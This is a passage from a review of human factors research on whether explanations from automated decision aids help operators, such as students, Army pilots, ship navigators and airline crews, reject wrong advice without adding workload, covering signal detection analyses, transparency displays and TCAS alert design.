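Testing whether reasons help people reject wrong advice requires giving them some wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. Few of the experiments with pilots and controllers did this, but laboratory researchers do it routinely, usually with students and a task taken from military planning. They count correct acceptances (following right advice) and correct rejections (refusing wrong advice). They need both counts because a participant who accepts everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

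### Choosing between two vehicles

In most of these studies, the participant plays an operator who sends uncrewed vehicles on search missions. For each mission she chooses between two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. A map shows each vehicle's route and three figures: how long the trip will take, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three. Another window shows each figure's importance as a percentage. If time counts for 80%, she can largely ignore the other two figures, but if the weights are 40%, 40% and 20%, she has to compare the vehicles on at least two. Symbols on the map mark rain, traffic and other conditions, which change a vehicle's figures if they lie on its route.

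A decision aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and labels one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The participant either accepts Plan A or chooses Plan B, typically within about half a minute. The aid is right on 80% of missions in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) and on 75% in an earlier version.

The basic display shows the advice and a table with larger rows for the more important figures. The fuller display adds the reasons by marking in the table which vehicle the aid rated as better on each figure, and by showing in three bar graphs the scores the aid calculated and the conditions it took into account. The basic display corresponds roughly to level 1 of the SAT model and the fuller one to all three levels, so "reasons" here include some projected outcomes.

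When the Recommender gives wrong advice, it has either left out a condition on a vehicle's route or misjudged the condition's effect. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a condition delays a vehicle by 14 minutes but the Recommender adds only 10. A participant with the fuller display can find this mistake by comparing the graph with the map. If the Recommender has left out a condition, the condition's symbol is missing from the graph. Some mistakes are too small to make the advice wrong, so participants cannot simply choose Plan B whenever they find one.

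The task is a favourable test of explanations because the wrong advice comes with visibly wrong reasons, and the correct figures are on the same screen. By contrast, a display explaining why MCAS was acting would have repeated the false sensor reading.

### Telling better judgement from more agreement

If participants accept more of the right advice when they see reasons, they may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may just be agreeing more often. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who is guessing. Bias (c) measures how far she leans towards one answer. In these studies, a negative value means that she leans towards agreeing. The formulas are:

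d′ = z(correct acceptances) − z(wrong acceptances)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptances) + z(wrong acceptances)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. Wrong acceptances are the share of wrong advice that the person fails to reject, so a person who rejects 60% of wrong advice has 40% wrong acceptances.

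Suppose an operator gets advice on 100 missions, and the advice is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, out of 80 | 64 (80%) | about 70 (88%) |
| Wrong plans rejected, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Wrong plans accepted | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.46 |

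The reasons help this operator make about 82 correct choices instead of 76. She improves not only because she agrees more often. If her sensitivity had stayed at 1.10, accepting 88% of the correct plans would have meant also accepting about 11 of the wrong ones.

But she is no better at catching errors and still accepts 8 wrong plans. If her bias had stayed at −0.29, the same gain in sensitivity would have raised her correct acceptances to about 84% and her correct rejections to about 66%. Her stronger tendency to agree cancelled the improvement in correct rejections.

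### What the experiments found

Real participants behave much like this invented operator. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw how confident the aid was, which made no overall difference. With the fuller display, correct acceptances rose from about 86% to 91%. Correct rejections barely changed, at 72% and 73%, so students accepted about seven of every 25 wrong plans with either display. Average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and bias went from −0.25 to −0.39. With the fuller display, students also made correct decisions about a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower.

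These percentages imply that students chose the right vehicle on about 83% of missions with the basic display and 87% with the fuller one. Without any aid, they had chosen correctly on about 83% of 20 practice missions. The comparison is rough because they had more experience by the main missions. Still, it suggests that the advice did little to improve their accuracy unless they could see the reasons for it.

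Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with this task, four earlier and two new. On average, the fuller display improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and raised trust. It did not lead participants to reject wrong advice more often, and it made them more inclined to agree with the advice. The gain in sensitivity came from accepting right advice more often.

The two new experiments gave weaker results than the earlier ones. In the first, with 73 students, the fuller display raised correct acceptances from 88% to 92% but did not improve sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that students could not develop a consistent way of using the reasons because the two displays alternated at random. In the second, with 88 students, each display had its own block of missions. The overall effect on sensitivity narrowly missed significance, but students with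 the fuller display were clearly more sensitive than those with the basic one in the last of the three blocks, though not in the first. People may therefore need practice before they benefit from reasons, in which case short experiments would underestimate the benefit.

The pool may also overstate the benefit, because it seems to leave out some unfavourable results. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency made participants agree more, reject less of the wrong advice and become less sensitive. That experiment cannot be among the four earlier ones in the pool, because all four showed better sensitivity. Shayne Loft worked on both the experiment and the pooled analysis. The experiment may have been left out because its version of the task was too different, but a reader who saw only the pooled result would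 not know that reasons can make judgement worse.

The six experiments also come from one research group and use nearly the same displays, so they cannot show how far the pattern extends. A wider meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gives some support for the growth in agreement. In it, transparency made people more accurate and also more dependent on the automation.

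### An experiment in which people caught more errors

The best-known exception is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed several types of uncrewed vehicle, and an agent offered a first- and a second-choice plan for each mission. They used three displays in turn, which showed the plan alone, the plan with reasons, and the plan with both reasons and statements of uncertainty (for example, that it was unclear how fog would affect a vehicle's speed).

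*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the results in more detail. Adding reasons raised correct acceptances by 11 percentage points, to 87%, and correct rejections by 12, to 67%. Adding uncertainty as well raised correct acceptances only to 89%, but correct rejections to 81%. Neither workload nor response time increased. By these figures, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong plans when they saw the plan alone, and about a fifth when they also saw the reasons and uncertainty.

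The kind of error may explain why Mercado's participants did better. Their agent was wrong because its calculation left out facts such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence, and the supporting information on the display was always accurate. A participant who had just read an intelligence message could see that the agent's reasons did not reflect it. In the Recommender task, participants have to find one wrong number or missing symbol among many correct ones. Mercado's agent was also wrong on three of eight missions, so checking was useful more often. The statements of uncertainty may also have helped by pointing to the part of the plan most likely to fail.

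With each display, participants completed only eight missions and received only three wrong recommendations, so the percentages are based on few decisions per person, although the increase was large. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* mentions another favourable result, from a study by Hussein and colleagues of a simulated drone swarm. They found that trust based on transparency increased correct rejections, while trust based on reliability made participants rely on the swarm more.

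### Reliable advice and risky decisions

If people check advice more when it is often wrong, reasons should help them more with a poor aid than with a good one. Gegoff and colleagues tested this with 193 participants, whose aid was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. All participants saw some of the aid's reasoning, with one display showing only its final scores and the other also showing how it had calculated them. Participants judged on every mission whether the aid's information was accurate, and a correct acceptance counted only if this judgement was also right.

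With the less detailed display, participants correctly accepted advice less often when the aid was unreliable, but with the more detailed display they did about equally well with either aid. Seeing the calculation evidently let them recognise good advice from an aid that often made mistakes. This is useful because operators who no longer trust a system may ignore it when it is right.

The more detailed display did not help participants reject wrong plans from the reliable aid. They rejected 65% of these plans with the more detailed display and 67% with the less detailed one. When the aid was unreliable, participants using the more detailed display rejected 76% of its wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues think that participants examined the reasons less closely when the aid was usually right. The evidence for this is modest, because the reliable aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 of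 the 120 missions and the effect of reliability on rejections did not differ significantly between the two displays.

The result for the reliable aid matters more in aviation and process control, because operators would not keep a system that was wrong a third of the time. Bainbridge also expected operators to miss the rare failures of a reliable system.

Higher stakes may help operators reject wrong advice more than reasons do. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants faced larger financial consequences on some missions than on others, and could pay to check the advice with a calculator. On high-risk missions they checked more often, reported more workload and rejected more of the wrong advice. With a more transparent display, they checked less often and their decisions were no more accurate.

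Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because the display saved effort and decision time. That is reasonable if the graphs served the same purpose as the calculator. But it also means participants used the reasons to save work rather than find more errors. The effect of risk is also uncertain. Tatasciore and colleagues set the stakes in the same way in their first experiment and found no effect on accuracy. Losing part of a small bonus is also a weak substitute for the danger of sending an aircraft to the wrong runway.

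### When more reasoning brings complacency back

In this research, complacency means accepting an agent's advice without adequate checking, and researchers usually measure it by counting how often operators accept wrong advice. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, asked whether showing operators the agent's reasoning reduces complacency. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, and an agent called RoboLeader sometimes suggested another route.

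In the first experiment, participants had information only about events on their current route. According to Bhaskara, one group saw just the recommendation to change route. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and how long ago the report had arrived, for example one hour.

Giving the reason reduced complacency, but adding the age of the report brought it back. Bhaskara reports that the group given only the reason accepted wrong advice significantly less often than either of the other groups, and that the groups did not differ in how often they refused good advice. This reverses the usual result with the Recommender, where reasons changed how often people accepted right advice but not how often they accepted wrong advice.

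The difference may come from what participants could see without the reasons. The basic Recommender display already contains every fact needed to choose a vehicle, so the graphs mainly save work. Wright's participants knew little about the alternative route, and the agent's reason gave them information to weigh that they otherwise lacked.

Wright and colleagues attribute the return of complacency to ambiguity. A participant who learns that a fog report is an hour old has to guess whether the fog has cleared, and if she cannot tell, it is easy to follow the agent. So the amount of information may matter less than whether the operator can use it. A controller, for example, could use the age of a weather report if she could also call up a newer one.

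In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the situation can offset some of the harm from confusing reasons. This fits the finding that turbine operators monitored better when their displays showed the state of the plant more clearly. The result also suggests that reasons add less when operators can already judge the alternatives.

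### Why people do not check the reasons they see

When operators accept wrong advice, researchers usually attribute it to automation bias, which means relying on an aid's output instead of checking it. Reasons can counter this bias only if people examine them, and someone who assumes the aid is probably right sees little need to.

One explanation is that people tend to avoid mental effort. Even when students could call up the fuller display without penalty, they did so on only 41% of missions. In theories of supervisory monitoring, people also attend to information according to the value they expect from it. If an aid is right nine times out of ten, nine out of ten careful checks will only confirm its advice, so operators turn to something more useful or save time by deciding at once.

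Agreeing more often can even maximise the number of correct choices. In the invented example, the operator with reasons has a sensitivity of 1.43 and receives right advice 80% of the time. By the standard formula of signal detection theory, she would make the most correct choices with a bias of about −0.97, roughly twice as strong as her actual −0.46. She would then accept about 95% of the right plans and make about 84 correct choices instead of 82, but she would also accept 12 wrong plans instead of 8.

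Whether the increase in agreement is a fault therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is. If both vehicles can do the job and one just uses more fuel, accepting a wrong plan is no worse than refusing a right one. In a cockpit or control room, accepting wrong advice can be much worse than refusing right advice, which often loses only some time or efficiency. Averages such as "percentage of correct decisions" give both errors equal weight, so a display that improves the average is not necessarily safer.

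The displays may also make it easier to confirm good advice than to detect bad advice. When Plan A is right, the green outlines and short bars let a student see quickly why. When it is wrong, similar outlines and bars make it look right too, and the student has to compare individual numbers with the map to find the flaw. If the aid has left out a storm, the only sign on the graph may be a missing symbol, which is as poor a cue as the vanished indicator in Sarter and Woods's simulator. A display might work better if it marked every condition on the route and showed which ones the aid had left out.

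Some researchers argue that the recommendation itself is the problem, because people who have already received an answer feel less need to work through the evidence. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. Each student did one block of missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and one block with the same information but no recommendations. One group received no additional information, one received the system's final scores, and one also saw how the system had calculated them.

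Students correctly judged whether the information was accurate 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% of the time with one. The difference was statistically significant and consistent with the argument, but it is too small to explain why people accept a quarter or more of the wrong advice. However, students made this judgement after choosing a vehicle, and having to make it on every mission may have led them to check more than they otherwise would have.

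Removing the recommendation did not improve students' choices. They chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one. Additional information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation, raising accuracy to 91%. Without a recommendation, students who had the information chose correctly 86% of the time, no better than those who had none. The overall test for an interaction between information and recommendation was not significant, so this contrast is tentative. Still, the results give designers little reason to withhold advice to make people think harder.

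None of these explanations is directly supported by evidence of what participants looked at. A student who accepts a wrong plan may have ignored the graph, or studied it and misunderstood it. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish the two, and propose using eye tracking or displays that hide information until the participant uncovers it. The difference matters because people who don't look need a cue that something deserves checking, while people who look and misunderstand need a clearer graph or more training.

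### Students and experienced operators

Most participants in this research were students with an hour or less of training, and their performance was often still improving when the experiment ended. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that experts may use reasons differently. An experienced operator could know which conditions an aid tends to misjudge and check those first, as air traffic controllers do with their existing tools. Experience could also reduce checking, because someone who has seen an aid give good advice for years has more reason to stop than a student who sees a wrong plan every few minutes.

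The task also makes refusing advice unusually easy. A student who doubts Plan A can choose Plan B with one click. A pilot who doubts a recommended airport has to find another one, and a controller who rejects a clearance has to devise her own while the traffic keeps moving. Operators might accept doubtful advice more often when they have to find the alternative themselves, even when the reasons given reveal its flaw.

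Another difference is that the students usually learned after each mission whether the aid had been right and whether they had chosen correctly, whereas operators may never find out that a plan they accepted was worse than the alternative. Despite these frequent chances to learn when to distrust the aid, the students still accepted about a quarter of its wrong plans with the fuller display.

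## When do explanations add workload or distract?

Students using the Recommender usually had about half a minute for each decision and nothing else to do. Pilots often have several tasks at once and less time for each, so reading an explanation takes attention away from other work. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested pilots under these conditions at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), they concluded that showing the automation's reasoning increased the pilots' workload and reduced their awareness. An earlier review from the same laboratory had recommended that automation explain its actions clearly. Among studies of professional pilots, the new experiment provides the most direct evidence against explanations, but its published averages support only part of the conclusion.

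### Four tasks at once

Twenty-four qualified Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at the same time on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of the tanks at a set level. They also retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, and when one of four lights came on, they had five seconds to press the matching button.

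The pilots had help from adaptive automation, which takes over tasks when a person seems overloaded and returns them when she seems to have too little to do. It could do any of the four tasks about as well as a beginner, or slightly better. The experimenters used a computer model that scored workload for each of 192 combinations of task demands, though a real system might estimate workload from heart rate or pupil size. When the score rose above an upper threshold, the automation selected the task whose removal would help most. When the score fell below a lower threshold, it selected a task to give back.

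The transparent display had an extra panel on the right of the screen that showed the pilot's estimated workload, the thresholds for turning automation on and off, and some controls for changing how the automation made its decisions. Pilots with the opaque display did not have this panel and saw only the automation's on/off switches in the lower left corner. The panel therefore explained each handoff by showing that estimated workload had crossed a threshold. Vogl and colleagues do not mention any display of why the automation chose, for example, the fuel task over the radio.

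The experimenters also varied who decided whether to hand off a task. In voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. In forced handoffs, the automation itself moved tasks back and forth, and the pilot could not overrule it. Each pilot worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues report that transparent displays raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005, η² = .29). η² estimates the share of variation in scores associated with the difference between displays, so both effects would be large. Voluntary handoffs had no significant overall effect on workload but improved awareness (p < .001, η² = .58) and trust (p = .002, η² = .34).

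The trust result came mainly from eye tracking. When pilots had made the handoff decision themselves, they watched the fuel task less while the automation ran it, but their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Less watching is also an ambiguous sign, because this automation performed at only about 80% and arguably needed some supervision.

Vogl and colleagues advise designers to use opaque displays and voluntary handoffs by default, and to show the automation's reasoning in training, in quiet phases of flight or on request. They would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies and accompany them with "clear justifications". This last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the rest, since pilots have the least time to read a justification in an emergency.

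### What the averages show

The table gives the main averages across both kinds of handoff. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores for their analysis, but the table uses the original signs, so a higher score is better.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the task (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
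| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score for answering the lights (0–100) | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| SAGAT comprehension (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| SAGAT projection (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Rate of looking back at the tracking task | 3.6 | 2.9 | Yes |

The pilots' workload ratings were nearly the same with both displays. The reported increase in workload comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, which also included pupil size, heart rhythm and task performance. Only two of the ten differed significantly between the displays when tested separately, and by the report's scoring rules, pilots did better on both measures with the transparent panel. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless write that the panel degraded multitasking and monitoring.

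The reversed signs may be the cause. After the reversal, a higher number meant more workload, so anyone reading it as an ordinary score would mistake a better performance for a worse one. Alternatively, the table of averages may be wrong and the conclusion right. Until someone corrects one or the other, the experiment is not good evidence that the panel raised workload. The multitasking measure, which showed by far the largest effect, was also new. When Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) described the software in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, they were still working to validate a multitasking measure for it.

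The claim about projection has the same problem. The average score was more than twice as high with the transparent panel, and the report's conclusion says that transparency supported projection, but its summary says that opaque displays had the advantage. The higher score may not mean that pilots understood the automation better, because one of the projection questions asked how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which is unrelated to why the automation acts.

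The averages do support the finding on comprehension. Scores fell most when the automation took over without asking, from 0.70 with the opaque display to 0.57 with the transparent one. With voluntary handoffs, they fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated since the previous round. Pilots who had operated the switches themselves had an obvious advantage, so this question probably exaggerates the benefit of voluntary handoffs.

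The panel evidently drew some of the pilots' attention away from their tasks, which may explain why comprehension fell. Eye tracking showed that, with the panel on the screen, pilots looked back at the tracking task about a fifth less often and at the fuel task about a tenth less often. Their tracking and fuel scores did not change significantly. The experiment therefore shows some distraction and a modest loss of comprehension, but no clear rise in workload or drop in performance.

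### A reason the pilots could hardly use

The software was built for research with non-pilots, and its four tasks are simplified versions of cockpit work. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reproduce the complexity, stress or stakes of a real mission, and they want to repeat the work in better simulators and in aircraft. Using professional pilots does not remove this limitation, because the tasks required little of their knowledge of flying.

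The kind of reason shown on the panel matters more. In the forced condition, pilots could not reverse a handoff, so knowing why it had happened did not inform any decision. In the voluntary condition, the panel might have helped them judge a suggestion, but pilots rarely need a graph to know they are busy. The workload estimate also did not help them centre the circle or tune the radio, so the panel took up attention while providing little benefit.

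An explanation of an early level-off would be much more useful to a pilot, but the Army experiment did not test this kind of explanation. The experiment supports not showing busy pilots a continuous display of the automation's inner workings, but it is weak evidence against giving them a short reason for an action they have to judge.

The experiment did reproduce one real difficulty, that of having an extra panel to look at. The nuclear crews who detected fewer deviations with separate agent displays may have had the same problem. Fast concurrent tasks make the problem worse, because a pilot who studies a graph for five seconds can miss a light altogether.

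### Navigators who had only to understand

A ship's navigator supervising an automated system may have more time. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that keeps a ship from colliding or running aground. They showed the navigators 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

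Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their reported mental workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Their reported workload may not have risen because they could slow down to absorb the extra information. With a strict deadline, they might have had to hurry or act before they had finished.

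Students using the Recommender, by contrast, made correct decisions slightly faster when it gave its reasons, probably because the graphs saved them arithmetic. The navigators' task was to understand the system, and its reasoning gave them more to understand. Their longer times may overstate the delay in practice, because the reported measure covers only the time to understand. A navigator who understands why a ship is turning might later spend less time working out its next move.

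Complex traffic generally lowered navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension. However, transparency offset the effect of complexity on comprehension, so navigators could still follow the system's reasoning in difficult traffic. This is encouraging because supervisors most need to know whether the reasoning is sound in difficult situations. But they may also have the least time to check it then, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about using transparency displays in time-critical work.

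The navigators' displays were also better grounded in users' needs than the Army panel. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes this research, the designers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information a supervisor would need, then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators. The Army panel showed how its automation worked, but Vogl and colleagues do not describe a similar study of what pilots needed to know.

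*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that layers of information about a collision avoidance system did not improve every level of situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but the researchers also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, in which supervisors may leave the decision to the system.

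### Explanations against the clock

These experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of time. Tatasciore and Loft varied the time available directly in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024). Participants in a task like the Recommender's had either 25 seconds or 12 seconds to decide. With the shorter deadline, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. The more transparent display improved accuracy, trust and ratings of usability, but it did not reduce the effects of time pressure.

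Tatasciore and Loft's experiment shows that explanations cannot make up for lost time, but it does not show that they stop working or become harmful at 12 seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that people decide correctly on 80% of missions without explanations and 85% with them, and that a short deadline lowers both figures by ten percentage points. People would still do better with explanations (75% against 70%), even though the explanations would not have reduced the harm done by the deadline.

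An earlier experiment by the same group, from 2023, added concurrent tasks that the aid did not automate. In a later summary of both experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues noted that transparency did not offset the negative effects of the extra tasks or the deadline. They suggest that participants did not make the best use of the additional information to verify the advice.

Even the busier versions of the task may be less demanding than working in a cockpit. In the 2025 version, participants had six seconds at the start of each mission to look over the mission and the conditions on the map. A pilot may have no time to prepare before an aircraft does something unexpected.

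People also differ in how well they can use explanations under these conditions. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that the ability to process explanations may depend on how well a person controls their attention. If so, some operators could gain a lot and others nothing even when there is a benefit on average, and these differences might matter for training and selection.

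### How long is an explanation?

A rough time budget shows when reading alone becomes a problem. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person reads four words a second:

reading time = number of words ÷ 4 words per second

The designers of collision avoidance systems assume that a pilot will begin to respond to a first command within about five seconds. Reading an explanation could use up all of that time before the pilot moves the controls. For example, the 20-word message "Climb now because the aircraft ahead is descending towards your altitude and will pass within 300 feet in 25 seconds" takes five seconds to read.

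| Situation | Time available | Share needed to read 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to follow a collision avoidance command | 5 seconds | 100% |
| Answering a light in the Army experiment | 5 seconds | 100% |
| Choosing a vehicle with the short deadline | 12 seconds | 42% |
| Choosing a vehicle with the long deadline | 25 seconds | 20% |
| Choosing another airport, if the crew have five minutes | 300 seconds | 2% |

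The pilot would also need time to find and check the message. Speech would leave her eyes free, but it is slower than reading. At 150 words a minute, the same message would last eight seconds, and she could not skip to the important part. A well-placed symbol or a label of a few words may take much less time than reading or hearing the full message. The limited time available in an emergency is therefore a reason to avoid full sentences, but not to leave out explanations altogether.

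### Why collision avoidance systems give orders

Airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for emergencies in which two aircraft are about to come too close. If both aircraft are equipped, their systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. According to FAA slides, the system looks for a direction that will achieve an adequate vertical distance between the aircraft. If climbing and descending would both do so, it prefers the one that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude.

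TCAS could state the reason for an order in a sentence, but the pilot hears only a short command. AeroSafety World (2011) lists commands such as "Level off, level off" and "Maintain vertical speed, maintain". One variant adds the word "crossing" when the aircraft will pass through the other aircraft's altitude. The word prepares the pilot for something that might otherwise look like a mistake, though it doesn't give the reason, and it takes almost no time to say.

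TCAS advisories depend on prompt obedience more than most advice does, because each aircraft's manoeuvre relies on the other moving in the agreed direction. A pilot who pauses to form her own opinion may undermine the solution for both aircraft. Guidance quoted in AeroSafety World says that "immediate and correct crew response to TCAS advisories is essential". It lists conflicting air traffic control clearances and fear of later scrutiny by the regulator among the reasons crews might hesitate.

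Pilots have also made errors that an explanation would probably not have prevented. An earlier version of TCAS used the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which required the pilot to climb or descend more slowly. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports that monitoring in Europe found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead. The next version replaced the command with "Level off, level off". These pilots needed a clearer instruction, and a sentence about the other aircraft would have delayed them without telling them which way to move the controls.

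TCAS lets pilots take in much of the reason for a command before they have to act. Its traffic display shows the other aircraft's position and altitude on a map, and a traffic alert normally comes before a command, which gives the crew a chance to look for the threat. This design is sensible because pilots get the context while they still have time to take it in, so the spoken command can be limited to the action they need to take immediately.

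### Matching the picture to the alert

Showing traffic creates a different problem, because pilots may interpret it differently from the alerting system. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a 1993 survey in which pilots reported deliberately not following 24.7% of TCAS commands. Sometimes they could see the other aircraft or had heard on the radio what it was going to do. In an earlier simulator experiment with aircraft approaching parallel runways, pilots did not comply with a modified TCAS on 40% of approaches, and the aircraft came too close more often in those cases.

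Pritchett and Hansman suspected that pilots and the alerting system were using different criteria. On parallel approaches, people tend to react when the other aircraft enters the airspace between the two paths. That movement is easy to see but doesn't predict collisions very well. A more advanced algorithm from MIT predicted collisions better, but its alerts could come earlier or later than a person would expect. If the display showed the algorithm's criterion, pilots might understand its alerts and follow them.

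They tested this with 12 participants, none of whom flew for an airline. Three were flight instructors and six had some flying experience. Each participant completed 36 simulated approaches and indicated when the other aircraft seemed to be turning towards them. The traffic display showed the strip, the algorithm's criterion or neither. Alerts were based on the strip or the algorithm, or were absent. The display and the alert could therefore agree, which the researchers call consonance, or contradict each other, which they call dissonance.

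Without alerts, participants tended to react when the displayed criterion indicated they should. When alerts followed the algorithm, participants responded fastest if the display also showed the algorithm's criterion, and their reactions differed most from the alerts if it showed the strip. These differences between displays were not statistically significant because reactions varied so much. When alerts were based on the strip, reactions came significantly closer to the alert with either criterion on the display, even the contradictory one. This result does not fit a simple account in which the display helps only when it agrees with the alert.

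In *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts*, Pritchett and Vandor (2001) studied situations they had designed to produce consonance or dissonance. The display either gave a clear explanation of the rationale behind the alert (consonance) or suggested a different basis for judging the danger (dissonance). They found that both consonance and dissonance could significantly affect how well participants detected collisions and how far they agreed with the alerts.

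Together these experiments suggest that a display can explain an alert without text, by drawing the alert's criterion on the map the pilot is already watching. This could reduce workload because, as Pritchett and Hansman point out, pilots who cannot easily verify a command may have to reconcile it with their own judgement, or may ignore the system entirely. But the evidence comes from small experiments on one unusual task, and a pilot's agreement with an alert is desirable only when the alert is right. Participants who saw the criterion still did not avoid collisions consistently.

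The approach works only if the criterion is simple enough to draw. The shape representing the MIT algorithm changed every second, and Pritchett and Hansman warned that this could be distracting. They thought some alerting systems would have to use logic too complex to show in a form pilots could understand quickly. Designers of those systems would have to choose between a simpler criterion that pilots can follow and a better one that pilots must take on trust.

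### Time, place and competing tasks

The amount of spare time operators have best explains the differences between these results. The navigators needed longer to understand the system's reasoning but did not report a higher workload, and participants with only 12 seconds still seem to have gained from seeing an aid's reasons. A pilot with five seconds to begin a manoeuvre has almost no time to read an explanation. Nobody has established exactly where the benefit disappears between these cases.

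Where the reason appears also matters, though the evidence is less direct. The Army panel and the nuclear agent displays gave operators another place to look, and both were associated with some loss of attention to the main work. The alert criterion on the traffic map and the markings beside pumps and valves appeared on displays that operators were already using, with more favourable results. None of these experiments tested the same reason in two places, so some of the difference may come from what the displays showed rather than where they showed it.

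Explanations are more likely to add workload or distract when the operator has competing tasks, which leave less spare time and make it riskier to look away. An explanation that helps a navigator with one system to interpret may distract a pilot who is also flying, answering the radio and watching for warning lights. Explanations can still help busy operators, though, because they are the least able to work out the reason for an automated action themselves.

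## What should be explained, when, and at whose request?

Operators can receive explanations during training, with each piece of advice, or only when they ask. These explanations can cover the automation's reasons, its confidence level, or the situations it handles badly. Researchers have tested most of these options one at a time, usually with students and simplified tasks. European regulators are drafting rules for AI in aviation that call for explanations.

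### Before the task or beside each decision

Operators who learn in advance how an aid works do not have to read about it at a busy moment. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tested this with a simple ship simulation. Under the collision regulations, a ship approaching another from the left should pass behind it, which usually means turning right. An aid called Caskade advised students which way to turn. Sometimes it advised turning left, against the usual rule, because that would leave more distance between the ships or need a smaller detour.

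In an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues, students were reluctant to turn left on the advice of an aid that did not take the regulations into account. Pharmer and colleagues added the regulations to the aid's calculation and told 72 students beforehand that the aid weighed the regulations along with safety and efficiency. A student who saw advice to turn left could then infer that the calculation had included the rule and that there was a good reason to depart from it. The advice appeared 16 seconds into each scenario, and students had eight seconds to act on it. It was wrong in four of the 32 scenarios that required a turn.

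Students followed 72% of the correct advice to turn, which Pharmer and colleagues compare with 66% in the earlier experiment. The students followed 68% of the wrong advice, compared with 85% earlier. Pharmer and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the instructions improved both compliance and performance.

The evidence for this is weak. The only comparison group is the students in the earlier experiment, who used a different algorithm, so the instructions may not have caused the change. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to left-turn advice, which students followed 61% of the time. They report the earlier figure as 48% in their results but 63% in their introduction, and the second figure would mean no improvement. They also contradict themselves on performance, reporting first that students steered more safely than in the earlier experiment and later that the distances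 between ships were equivalent. The finding that students followed wrong advice less often is more promising, but each student received only four wrong recommendations.

The MD-11 experiment by Feary and colleagues is a fairer comparison, because two of its groups flew with the same labels and only one of them had taken the course. The course brought no significant improvement. It taught a method for working out what the aircraft was doing, whereas Caskade's users only had to remember that the aid took the rule into account. Advance instruction may work better for a single fact that settles a recurring doubt than for reasoning that operators must reconstruct in flight.

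### Reasons or confidence

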